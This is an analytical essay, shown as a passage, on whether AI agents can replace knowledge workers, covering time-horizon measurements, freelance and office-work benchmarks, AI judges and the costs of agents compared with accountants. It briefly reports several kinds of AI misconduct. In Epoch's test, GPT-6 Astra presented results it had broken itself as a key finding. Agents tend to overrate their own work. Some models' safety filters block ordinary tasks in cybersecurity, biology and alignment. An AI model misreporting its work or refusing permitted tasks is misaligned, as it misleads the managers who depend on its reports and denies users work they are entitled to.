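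If the length of task agents can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will rise tenfold in a year, from one working week to ten. That extrapolation is risky because equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for AI, as Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are a factor of ten. Some of the early growth in the table may therefore have been easy to achieve. Difficulty could also level off or rise sharply among tasks of several weeks, but there are few data on tasks that long.

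### Work that a computer can check and work that needs judgement

Results on the new open-ended tasks were much less impressive. In one task, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

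METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But a design can apparently barely meet a minimum standard and still not be one a researcher would choose to use. Managers see the same problem in reports that have no errors but don't help anyone make a decision.

The contrast arises because developers train models with reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every attempt. A computer can run a program or check a proof thousands of times a day, but judging whether a research question was a good choice may take a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the same pattern in other measurements. The three metrics that showed faster progress mostly covered programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and Epoch AI warns that other work may not have sped up as much.

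METR's evaluations of single models now include both tasks that can be scored objectively and tasks that need judgement. Before Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) tested it for ten working days on five tasks. One was a limited-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, which a clock can score. Another used a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and does not present the result as a forecast for office work. It also has too few judgement tasks to draw a trend line for them yet.

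Some of the accountant's work can also be checked automatically. A program can compare the ledger with the bank statement, and the freight estimate with the invoice once it arrives. But no program can check whether a paragraph on travel spending answers the question the finance chief was about to ask, or whether an odd entry deserves a phone call. An agent's success on long software tasks is therefore good evidence about how well it would match the records, but weak evidence about how well it would write the paragraph.

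AI companies have started to publish figures on how long a task their models can finish in their own offices, and these are far lower than METR's. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on the real tasks its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. Models succeeded 80 percent of the time on real tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes long at Google. The extrapolated horizons for the same models were roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

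This comparison is indirect because the longer figures come from converting scores on a general capability index into hours, not from METR measurements. Critics also told Naam that some of the tasks employees give a model may be impossible for anyone, which would unfairly lower the companies' figures. Even if these problems exaggerated the gap fivefold, the real tasks agents can finish would still be more than six times shorter than the extrapolations suggest. METR's earlier studies also found evidence of such a gap, since agents did worse on messier tasks and their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic test.

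### Whether success rises smoothly or suddenly

A time horizon can make it seem that AI becomes able to do tasks one length at a time, so that an occupation is safe until the horizon reaches the length of its tasks. MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of computing, tested this idea in April 2026 in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. The researchers took more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and people who do those jobs gave more than 17,000 judgements of AI systems' work.

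Researchers found that models' success rate on tasks that take a person three to four hours rose steadily, from about 50 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continues, models would succeed at most text-based tasks 80 to 95 percent of the time by 2029. Success here means work of minimally sufficient quality, and models would take longer to reach those rates at a higher standard.

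In 2024, models managed half of the three-to-four-hour tasks in this study, while GPT-4o's horizon on METR's tasks was five minutes. This gap of about fortyfold is a good reason to always say what the tasks were and who judged them when quoting a horizon. In much office writing, no single error ruins the whole document, but a program that doesn't run is useless.

METR's figures also imply faster improvement than the MIT study found. With the slope used above and the horizon doubling every 131 days, the success rate on a task would have risen from 50 to about 81 percent over the same 15 months, rather than to 65 percent. But even METR's figures imply gradual change. Raising the success rate on one task from 20 to 80 percent requires the horizon to grow about a hundredfold, which takes two years even if it doubles every 3.6 months.

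Success at whole jobs could rise more abruptly. In the earlier example of a close with 20 steps, a steady improvement from 90 to 98 percent accuracy on each step would raise the share of months with a correct close from 12 to 67 percent. A study of separate tasks would not reveal this jump.

### A newcomer's hours

METR's caveat about its human times is the most relevant to the claim about learning. The people it pays know their field but have never seen the project before. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who already knows the project would be faster. METR adds that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do eight hours of an experienced employee's ordinary work.

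Suppose the accountant explains a gap in freight costs in 30 minutes. A qualified freelancer would need four hours, because they would have to discover that the freight company invoices late, find somebody who knows about the dispatcher's spreadsheet and work out which of two similar ledger accounts to use. On METR's scale this is a four-hour task. An agent with a 40-hour horizon and the same slope as before would succeed about 80 percent of the time. Using the accountant's 30 minutes on the curve would wrongly give 93 percent.

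The difference between those two rates roughly indicates how much learning the job would help an agent. If company context helps an agent as much as it helps a person, learning the job would reduce the task to a 30-minute one and cut the agent's failure rate from 20 percent to 7 percent. METR has not tested whether context helps agents that much.

General progress could bring the same improvement without learning on the job. Context made this task eight times shorter, and a horizon eight times longer has the same effect on the curve. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that takes about 11 months. An agent with a long enough horizon could work out the task from scratch at each monthly close, as a very good consultant would, and the employer might not care that it had forgotten the previous month. This is the best argument against treating continual learning as essential, and it is stronger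 now than when Patel first wrote about the subject.

The time horizon covers only what a newcomer can find out by working longer. Extra hours with the files would not supply unwritten knowledge, such as what warehouse staff mean by "nearly done". METR leaves such knowledge out of its tasks so that the test is fair to people and agents who have just arrived. The time horizon could therefore keep doubling for years without showing whether agents are getting better at the parts of an accountant's job that depend on unwritten knowledge.

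## Whether finished work meets an employer's standard

An agent that can work for a week still has to deliver something its employer will use. Most of METR's tasks have a clear test of success, but a budget report or a floor plan doesn't, so researchers use three main standards to judge whether an agent has done such work well enough. Depending on the standard, the leading models of February 2026 could be said to succeed 74 percent of the time or 4 percent of the time.

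### Three verdicts on one report

In a checklist test, someone who knows the work lists what it should contain, and the score is the share of those items that the agent's version meets. In a blind preference test, professionals compare the agent's version with a colleague's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one. In an acceptance test, a judge decides whether a client or manager would accept the whole piece of work as finished.

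Suppose the agent and the accountant each write a report comparing June's spending with the budget, with these invented results:

| Standard | Agent's report | Accountant's report |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist of 20 items | 18 met | 16 met |
| Preference of ten outside accountants | 7 choose it | 3 choose it |
| Finance chief's decision | Sends it back | Accepts it |

The agent's report has a clear summary and good charts, and it explains every overspend above $10,000, as written policy requires. But June's freight invoice has not arrived and the agent has not estimated it, so the report overstates the month's profit by $38,000. The accountant's report has no charts and leaves a few details unfinished, but its profit figure is right and it explains the travel spending. The finance chief can show the accountant's report to the board that afternoon.

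The agent fails one checklist item out of 20 for leaving out the freight, the same as for leaving out a chart. The checklist's author could give freight more weight, but a checklist covers only what its author thought of, and nobody had written down the finance chief's interest in travel. The outside accountants could not notice the freight problem because they did not know that this company's freight invoices come late. They chose the report that was easier to read, and they might have chosen one even if both had been useless.

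Judging work by whether it is accepted catches the most important mistake here, but it counts a report that needs one more line as a failure, just like an empty file. Agents could therefore improve a great deal before their acceptance rate rose, and an employer who looked only at that rate would overlook drafts worth repairing. The result also depends on who decides, since a finance chief in a hurry might have accepted the agent's report too.

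### The Remote Labor Index

The best-known test of whether an employer would accept finished work is the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built it with the data company Scale AI. The researchers bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork for an average of $41 a project. Each sample included the brief, the accompanying files and the finished product. The researchers collected 550 projects from these freelancers and had 240 after checking them and adding some from other sources.

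The work is mostly visual or musical. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives examples such as a 3D model and animations of a set of earbuds, an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular group of instruments, and designs for the interior of an apartment. The freelancers reported spending an average of 28.9 hours per project, with a median of 11.5. Their average price was $633, and the median was $200.

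An agent receives the brief and the files and works alone. Three people then compare the result with the freelancer's work. They vote on whether it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's did and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could meet every item and still fall below a professional standard.

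The judges agreed with each other 94.4 percent of the time, but nearly every project failed, and two judges who each passed a random 3 percent of projects would also agree 94 percent of the time. They spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each comparison, so they may have missed faults that a client would discover later. However, the standard may be too strict, since a client might accept slightly worse work than the freelancer's at a fraction of the price. A second freelancer with the same brief would also sometimes fall short of the first, so an agent wouldn't need to reach 100 percent to match human freelancers.

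In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed five each and GPT-5 passed four, so their ranking meant little. The six projects Manus passed were mostly cheap ones. Freelancers had earned $1,720 for them, about 1.2 percent of the $143,991 that all 240 cost.

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the agents' failures by cause. About 46 percent of deliverables were of poor quality, 36 percent were incomplete and 18 percent had corrupted files, and some had more than one of these problems. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes included sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

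### How the best rate reached 16 percent

The best automation rate rose more than sixfold over the next eight months. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. The previous highest rate was 4.2 percent, for Opus 4.6.

Many people quote 16.1 percent for Fable 5, as Import AI (2026) did, because the Center first published that figure. It covered only 218 of the 240 projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the US government restricted access to the model before the team could evaluate the rest. Fable 5 passed 35 of the 218, so it would have scored 14.6 percent even if it had failed the other 22. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the missing projects were spread evenly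 across fields and levels of difficulty.

The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, now also shows 15.8 percent, which fits 38 successes in 240 projects, so judges have probably scored the rest since. The revision matters less than the sample size, because with 240 projects the 95 percent interval runs from about 12 to 21 percent. That whole range is still far above the score of any agent in 2025.

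Some of the rise came from giving the agents more time and better tools. Brand and Burnham report that the original agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026 they had 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one, and more than 30 professional programs. These changes alone do not explain Fable 5's result, because the team had already extended the time and added software before it tested Opus 4.5, which scored only about 4 percent.

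The July agents also had a reviewer, a second agent that opened the finished files, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revised its work until the reviewer approved it or the money ran out. The Center found this especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work, but it gives no figure for the improvement. Including a reviewer is fair, since an employer could use one too, but it means the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent measures progress in whole systems and not in models alone.

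Fable 5 also had a larger budget, $150 per project compared with $50 for the other two models. The Center set the higher limit because Fable 5 costs more per token and would otherwise have run out of money on too many projects. The extra money therefore bought less than three times as much computation, but it could still account for part of Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8. The Center plans to study how spending affects the results.

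All these scores predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best agents can probably complete more than 16 percent of the projects now. Fable 5 failed more than four in five projects. The Center shows three examples of Fable 5's work, including an engagement ring with crudely rounded prongs, and considers none of them good enough for a client.

### Long projects were no harder

The Center grouped these projects by the hours that freelancers had needed and found that each model's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the hours increased. It therefore decided against calculating time horizons. Agents could not transcribe music or try out a fast video game, which a professional does quickly, but they finished in minutes some programming and digital art that would take a person hours.

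METR's results could still hold for software, because METR compares long and short tasks of fairly similar kinds. The Remote Labor Index mixes many fields, and an agent may do better on a 40-hour data project than on a two-hour drawing. Longer work could be harder within each field, but 38 successes are too few to show it.

An employer should therefore sort a job's tasks first by type and then by length. In the monthly close, the agent is more likely to fail at a paragraph on travel spending that takes 20 minutes to write than at 35 hours of matching bank statement lines.

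### When one AI judges another

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center tried to automate it. It had a leading AI model open both versions of a project in real software, inspect them and judge whether a client would accept the agent's version. The team adjusted the AI judge's threshold until it passed about 3 percent of the work of four older models, about the same share that human judges had passed, and then used it to assess two newer models.

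| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge ranked the models in almost the same order as people did, but it accepted two to three times as much of the newer models' work. It also missed most of the difference between the newer models. People accepted a third more projects from Opus 4.8 than from GPT-5.5, while the judge accepted only 5 percent more.

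One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the model to notice this. Agents are bad at operating 3D software, so an AI judge can miss a fault for the same reason that the AI worker made it. Newer models probably make this worse because their work looks more finished than the work the team used to tune the judge.

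This casts some doubt on other tests with AI judges, including the *Continual Learning Exam*. The errors there may be smaller, since checking whether a document contains the right figure is easier than judging a design. OpenAI found that its automated grader for GDPval, a test of office tasks, agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

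A company that wants one agent to check another's accounts should have a person check a sample of the same accounts, and repeat this whenever either model changes. Otherwise nobody will know whether a higher pass rate comes from better accounts or from accounts that only look better.

### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI tested agents on the work of its own staff. In February 2026 one of its researchers tried to hand his tasks over to AI. It failed all of them, though he expected this to change by the end of the decade. In October Epoch published a larger test, which gave six models 11 tasks ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task had a checklist based on what Epoch expects of an employee, and a score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task.

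*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65 percent. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean that the models could do 65 percent of the work. The items they met may also have been the easier ones. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out.

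The most worrying failure came in a small experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. It set their token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. The error might make the work fail a few items on a checklist, but a manager who believed the finding could make a bad decision because of it.

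In a design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while an Epoch designer produced a simple one. The models generally did better at programming and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or learning a pattern from examples.

Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch removed chart-making from the test and now partly automates it in daily work. This is sensible, but it makes the average score a poor guide to progress. If Epoch removes every task that agents master, the score can stay at 65 percent while Epoch hands over more and more work. Counting the tasks handed over would be more informative.

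The newest models still fall short of the standard for employees. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on Epoch's tasks, and none met it. There were only eleven tasks, all from one research group, whose staff study AI and may be better than most managers at spotting its mistakes. But the tasks are real, and the people judging the work know what the organisation needs.

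### Why other tests give such different scores

On three other tests of professional work, the best scores range from 19 to 74 percent, depending on the work and on what counts as success.

| Test | Work | What counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, from OpenAI | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, about 7 hours each | Experts prefer the AI's work to a professional's or call it a tie | 74%, GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026 |
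| Epoch's own work | 11 tasks at a research group | Share of the checklist met | 65%, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 |
| APEX-Agents, from Mercor | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, about 2 hours each | An AI judge checks facts against a list | 30%, Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
| GDPx, from SemiAnalysis | 206 very hard tasks in 11 fields | Partial credit in some fields, all or nothing in law and finance | 19.3%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
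| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, about 29 hours each | Judges would accept the whole project | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5, July 2026 |

The GDPval and APEX-Agents scores are ten months old, and newer models would presumably do better. Another organisation has a version of GDPval that ranks models against each other. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a more recent score from that version, 1,861 points for Opus 5, which is over 100 more than Fable 5. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of comparisons. The ratings don't measure how often either model would beat a professional.

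Most of the difference in scores between the tests remains when the model is the same. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 scored 4 percent on the Remote Labor Index and 30 percent on APEX-Agents, and Brand and Burnham thought it might well exceed 74 percent on GDPval.

Much of the difference comes from how the researchers chose the work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which suit language models. The Remote Labor Index favours visual work because its judges must be able to inspect the results in a web browser. Mercor used AI to help make its tasks harder. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to be worth their price, such as chip design and quantitative trading. A low score on a deliberately hard test is weak evidence of how AI would perform in ordinary office work.

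An agent's score also depends on the grading standard. An agent that meets 95 percent of checklist items scores 95 percent if every item earns credit, but it can score far less if one missed item fails the whole task, as in the *Continual Learning Exam*. A GDPval score should be read differently because it comes from head-to-head comparisons, in which two equally good professionals would each win about half the time, apart from ties.

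Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score lower on GDPx because their safety filters block some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking without those fields. The main ranking is more useful to an employer in biology, since work the filters block doesn't get done. The refusals matter little to an employer who needs an accountant.

None of these percentages directly measures how many jobs AI could replace. By February 2026, models had matched professionals on GDPval, yet Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* found that their effect on the economy was still limited. Brand and Burnham expect that even near-perfect scores on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index would mainly lead people to delegate more tasks and spend more time planning and checking, which fits the weak form of the claim about replacing knowledge workers.

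### Missing context, weak judgement or poor tool use

Most of these tests gave agents the context they needed, so the results don't clearly show that agents failed mainly because they did not know the employer, which would have supported Patel's argument about learning on the job. Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief and its files were sufficient, and left out projects that required talking to the client or working in a team. GDPval also supplies everything relevant, apart from what an agent can look up online.

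APEX-Agents gives agents more files than they need, including duplicates and half-finished projects for unrelated clients, so they have to work out which documents matter. This is closer to what a new employee faces on the first day, although the files still contain the answer.

The freelance projects may still lack some context. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* points out that real clients give less complete instructions than GDPval's tasks do. But the judges assessed the work as a reasonable client would, not as the particular client who ordered it, so a wish that only that client knew about should not have counted against the agent.

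Poor tool use explains more of the failures, especially in 2025. Agents delivered corrupted files and could not properly check a 3D building or a game they had made. The test setup caused part of this. Photoshop, for instance, did not run on the agents' computers, so they had to use a less capable program. Agents have since become better at operating software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent in about 75 minutes.

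The failures in Epoch's examples look more like weak judgement than missing information. GPT-6 Astra had chosen the token limit itself and had the information it needed to see why answers were missing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of a good chart. More company files would probably not have helped either model.

Yet the chart also offers some support for Patel. An employee can learn a house style from examples and corrections, but Fable 5.1 did not learn it from the examples it had. Its apparent poor judgement may partly be a failure to learn from experience. Better memory would not fix that, because the agent would still draw the wrong lesson from the examples it remembered.

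An employer can separate these causes by having the agent redo rejected work, changing one thing at a time. Suppose the finance chief has rejected 40 of the agent's reports. When the agent redoes them with a page of facts about the company, 18 pass. When it redoes them without that page but with a person operating the accounting software for it, six others pass. The remaining 16 fail both times, most likely because of weak judgement. Learning the company's facts could fix at most 18 reports, unless the agent also learned to judge better.

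### What a test of learning would need

None of these tests can settle the claim about learning, because each task is separate. The agent never works for the same client twice. It also never asks a question or hears what the client thought of its last attempt, so learning quickly from an employer would not raise its score.

A better test would give agents a series of assignments from one employer. Some of the necessary facts and preferences should be unwritten, so that the agent has to ask about them or learn them from corrections. The manager who gives the corrections should also decide whether to accept the later work, without knowing who did it. As in the accountant's six-week trial, a copy of the agent without the earlier experience should do the same later assignments.

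Acceptance is a yes-or-no result, so a test of whether corrections improve an agent's work has to be fairly large. Suppose 16 companies each provide 12 assignments. The agent does the first six and receives corrections, and then two copies of it, one with the corrections and one without, each do the last six. Each copy therefore finishes 96 assignments. If the results are independent, the test has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 50 to 70 percent.

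Qualified people who are new to each company should do the same 12 assignments. If their acceptance rate rose from 50 to 80 percent while the agent's rose from 50 to 55, slow learning would be holding the agent back. If the newcomers hardly improved either, company context would matter less in those jobs than Patel assumes. If the copy of the agent without experience produced acceptable work 90 percent of the time, an employer would have little reason to wait for an agent that learns.

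## Comparing the cost of an agent with the cost of a worker

An employer can save money with an agent whose work it often rejects, if the agent is cheap and the rejected work is quick to repair. It can also lose money with an agent whose work it nearly always accepts, if the rare mistakes are expensive. The figure to compare with a worker's cost is the expected cost of a finished task:

$$C = M + R + (1-a)F + eD + \frac{T}{N}$$

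Suppose one part of the monthly close, matching the largest customers' payments to their invoices, takes the accountant four hours. At $67 an hour, that costs $268. The table defines each term and gives an invented value for an agent doing the same task.

| Term | Meaning | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | Computing, including the agent's false starts | | $20 |
| R | A person's time to review the result | Half an hour | $33.50 |
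| (1 − a)F | The chance that the reviewer rejects the work, times the cost of repairing it | 40% of three hours | $80.40 |
| eD | The chance that an error gets past the reviewer, times the damage it does | 1% of $5,000 | $50 |
| T/N | The cost of teaching the agent the job, divided by the number of tasks that use the lessons | Left out for now | |

The agent's reconciliation costs about $184, or $84 less than the accountant's. But if an error gets through 3 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, the cost rises to $284 and the accountant is cheaper. If the error rate stays at 1 percent and the reviewer accepts 90 percent of the agent's work instead of 60, the cost falls to $124.

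The $268 leaves out the accountant's mistakes, which a fair comparison would include along with the agent's. If one in a hundred of the accountant's reconciliations contained an unnoticed $5,000 error, the true cost of the accountant would be $318, and even the agent with the 3 percent error rate would be cheaper.

The hourly figure should include benefits as well as wages. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), private employers paid an average of $72.99 an hour for professional staff in March 2026, and benefits made up about 31 percent of that. The accountant's $67 is a little below that average. The agent saves less on work done by cheaper staff, because its computing and errors cost the same whoever reviews its work. With the first set of assumptions, the agent saves money only if an hour of the worker's time costs more than about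 $30. Office and administrative staff cost an average of $36.42 an hour, so the agent would save only $14 on four hours of their work.

### The hours that remain

In the $184 case, the accountant still spends half an hour on review and an average of 1.2 hours on repairs, for a total of 1.7 of the original four hours. At 90 percent acceptance, the total falls to 0.8 hours.

The company pays the accountant by the year, so the $84 is a real saving only if the company pays for fewer hours or has other useful work for the accountant in the 2.3 hours the agent frees. Otherwise it pays the same salary plus the computing bill. Even if the agent did the whole 60-hour close on these terms, it would free 34.5 hours a month, less than a quarter of the accountant's time, so a company with one accountant would still need that accountant.

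An accounting firm that closes the books for 100 such companies needs 6,000 hours of work a month, or 40 accountants. With the agent, it would need 17, or eight at 90 percent acceptance. An agent that saves the same amount per task can therefore replace most of the accountants at one employer and none at another.

### Review and repair

The most useful measurements of review time come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of office tasks. An average task took a professional 404 minutes and cost $361 in wages. Reviewing a model's version took 109 minutes and cost $86. The computing for GPT-5's version cost about 76 cents, or 1/474 of the professional's wages.

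People who count only token prices stop there. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that models did the tasks roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts, though it added that these figures left out the human input that real work requires. Including that input almost eliminates the saving. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the professional's 39 percent of the time. If somebody reviews each result once and redoes the task whenever the model falls short, the expected cost is

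$$0.76 + 86 + 0.61 \times 361 \approx 307$$

dollars, which makes GPT-5 1.18 times cheaper than the professional. GPT-4o's computing cost only about 7 cents, but its work won just 12.5 percent of the time, so using it cost more than not using AI at all.

Acceptance has since risen a lot, to 74 percent with GPT-5.2 Pro. At that rate, the same formula gives a cost of about $180 plus computing. People would still work 214 of the original 404 minutes and spend about half of that time on review. Even if all the work were accepted, the 109 minutes of review would remain unless the employer let some work go unchecked.

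People would still work 214 of the original 404 minutes, including 109 on review. Those 109 minutes would remain even if all of the agent's work were accepted, unless the employer no longer checked every piece.

The half hour of review assumed for the reconciliation is optimistic compared with GDPval, whose reviewers needed 27 percent of the time that the task itself took. For four hours of work, that would be 65 minutes, which would raise the agent's cost from $184 to $223. However, those reviewers were seeing each task for the first time, and an accountant who checks the same reconciliation every month should be faster. GDPval also assumes that a person redoes rejected work from the beginning, although GPT-5's losing work was most often judged usable but weaker than the professional's.

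A company can also send rejected work back to the agent before anyone repairs it. If a second attempt has the same 60 percent chance of passing, this lowers the expected cost from $184 to $157. But agents often fail the same task every time. If the second attempt always fails, the expected cost rises to $205, because the accountant has reviewed two bad reconciliations instead of one. Sending work back makes sense when the reviewer can tell the agent what was wrong with it.

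Longer review can save more money than it costs. Suppose another half hour of checking cuts the chance of an unnoticed error from 3 percent to 1 percent. The extra time costs $33.50 and prevents $100 of expected damage, so the total falls from $284 to $217 and the agent is cheaper than the accountant again. But the accountant now works 2.2 of the four hours, so the company saves less labour than it hoped.

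### Why bills stay high while prices fall

The price of a given level of AI performance is falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

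Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls from about threefold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used posted prices from 86 providers and found much slower declines of about 10 percent a year for the same model and about 52 percent for the same quality. Part of the difference is probably that Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu's index covers the market more broadly.

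Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because models that reason at length had increased token use faster than token prices fell. Agents use still more tokens because they read files, try things and check the results. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the $20 of computing in the example would pay for a 200-step session in which the agent's context grows steadily to 400,000 tokens, half of them written by the agent. Rereading the cached context would cost $8, storing it $4 and the agent's own writing $8.

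Harder work can cost far more. 新智元 reported that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on about 16 percent of projects in the Remote Labor Index, with a spending limit of $150 per project. If it had spent the full $150 on every project, each success would have cost more than $900 in computing, compared with the freelancers' average price of $633. Actual spending may have been well below the limit, but even $50 per project would come to more than $300 per success, not including the cost of reviewing the failures.

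Employers have a good reason to keep buying expensive models. In the reconciliation example, raising the acceptance rate by ten percentage points saves $20 in repairs, as much as making the computing free. Suppose last year's model now costs $2 per reconciliation and its work is accepted 50 percent of the time, while the newest model costs $20 and its work is accepted 60 percent of the time. The total cost is $186 with the old model and $184 with the new one, because the new model saves $20 in repairs and adds only $18 in computing.

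The newest model can add little on work that an older model already does well. Kan and colleagues say that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. New abilities also carry a premium at first. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given performance level initially falls 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later, and they suggest that competition may gradually remove the premium. A company that always buys the newest model keeps paying this premium. Total spending also grows when companies give agents more work. *The Epoch Brief* reported that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding was rising rapidly while prices fell sharply.

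Some of the fall in prices may not last. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors cover large losses at AI companies, so users may be paying less than the service costs. But computing is a small part of the cost of the reconciliation. A further 13-fold fall in its price would cut computing from $20 to about $1.50 and the total from $184 to $165, because the accountant would still work 1.7 hours.

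### Spreading the cost of teaching

Teaching the agent is worthwhile if it saves more in repairs than it costs. Suppose the accountant spends 40 hours correcting the agent and explaining the company's practices, which costs $2,680, and the share of its reconciliations that are accepted rises from 60 to 90 percent. Repairs then cost an average of $60 less per reconciliation, so the savings cover the cost of teaching after 45 reconciliations. At one a month, that takes almost four years.

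The table shows the cost per reconciliation in the first year, including the $124 for the work itself.

| Who can use the lessons | Teaching cost per reconciliation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One company, one reconciliation a month | $223 | $347 |
| One company, one reconciliation a week | $52 | $175 |
| 1,000 companies, one a month each, all lessons shared | $0.22 | $124 |
| 1,000 companies, one a month each, 30 hours of lessons shared and 10 hours specific to each company | $56 | $180 |

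In the first row, the taught agent costs more than the accountant and far more than the untaught agent, which costs $184. For that year, the company would spend less if it taught the agent nothing and kept correcting its work. In the last row, the taught agent costs only slightly less than the untaught one. Sharing has made 30 of the 40 hours of teaching almost free, but the ten hours about this company's own customers and ledger still cost $56 per reconciliation because no other company can use them.

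An agent that learns from ordinary corrections could cost less to train than one that needs separate lessons. An accountant has to repair rejected work anyway, so if the agent learned from the repairs without further explanation, teaching it would take almost no extra time. An agent that needs 40 hours of lessons can learn just as much and still be a bad investment for a small company.

In some ways, the first-year figures make the agent look too expensive compared with an accountant. Lessons about how customers pay also help with other parts of the close, which spreads their cost over more tasks. A new accountant would also need training, and would take that knowledge with them when they left. But a change of accounting software could make many of the agent's lessons useless long before the 45th reconciliation.

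### Errors that an average hides

The $50 allowance for errors is an average, and very different risks can have the same average. A 1 percent chance of losing $5,000 and a one in 100,000 chance of paying $5 million to a forger both average $50 per reconciliation. The company can cover the $5,000 loss from a month's income, but the $5 million loss might put it out of business. It should estimate what the worst plausible error would cost, whoever is liable for it, and limit what the agent can do alone. Requiring a person to approve every payment above $10,000 would add a little review time and remove most of the risk of the larger loss.

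*GDPval* provides some evidence on how often serious errors happen. Experts rated the GPT-5 work that had lost in comparisons with human work, and called about 3 percent of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as recommending fraud. That is at most 1.8 percent of all GPT-5's work before review. If reviewers caught half of these errors, at most 0.9 percent would get through, close to the 1 percent in the example. But the paper's cost comparison leaves out the damage from such mistakes, which it warns can be disproportionately expensive in some fields.

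A single company would have trouble measuring the agent's rate of unnoticed errors, even though the difference between 1 and 3 percent determines whether the agent saves money. If 300 reconciliations in a row contained no unnoticed errors, the company could be 95 percent confident that the rate was below about 1 percent. At one reconciliation a month, that would take 25 years. Testing the agent on restored ledgers from past months would be quicker, but five years of records would provide only 60 reconciliations.

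## Whether a system that keeps learning can be trusted with the work

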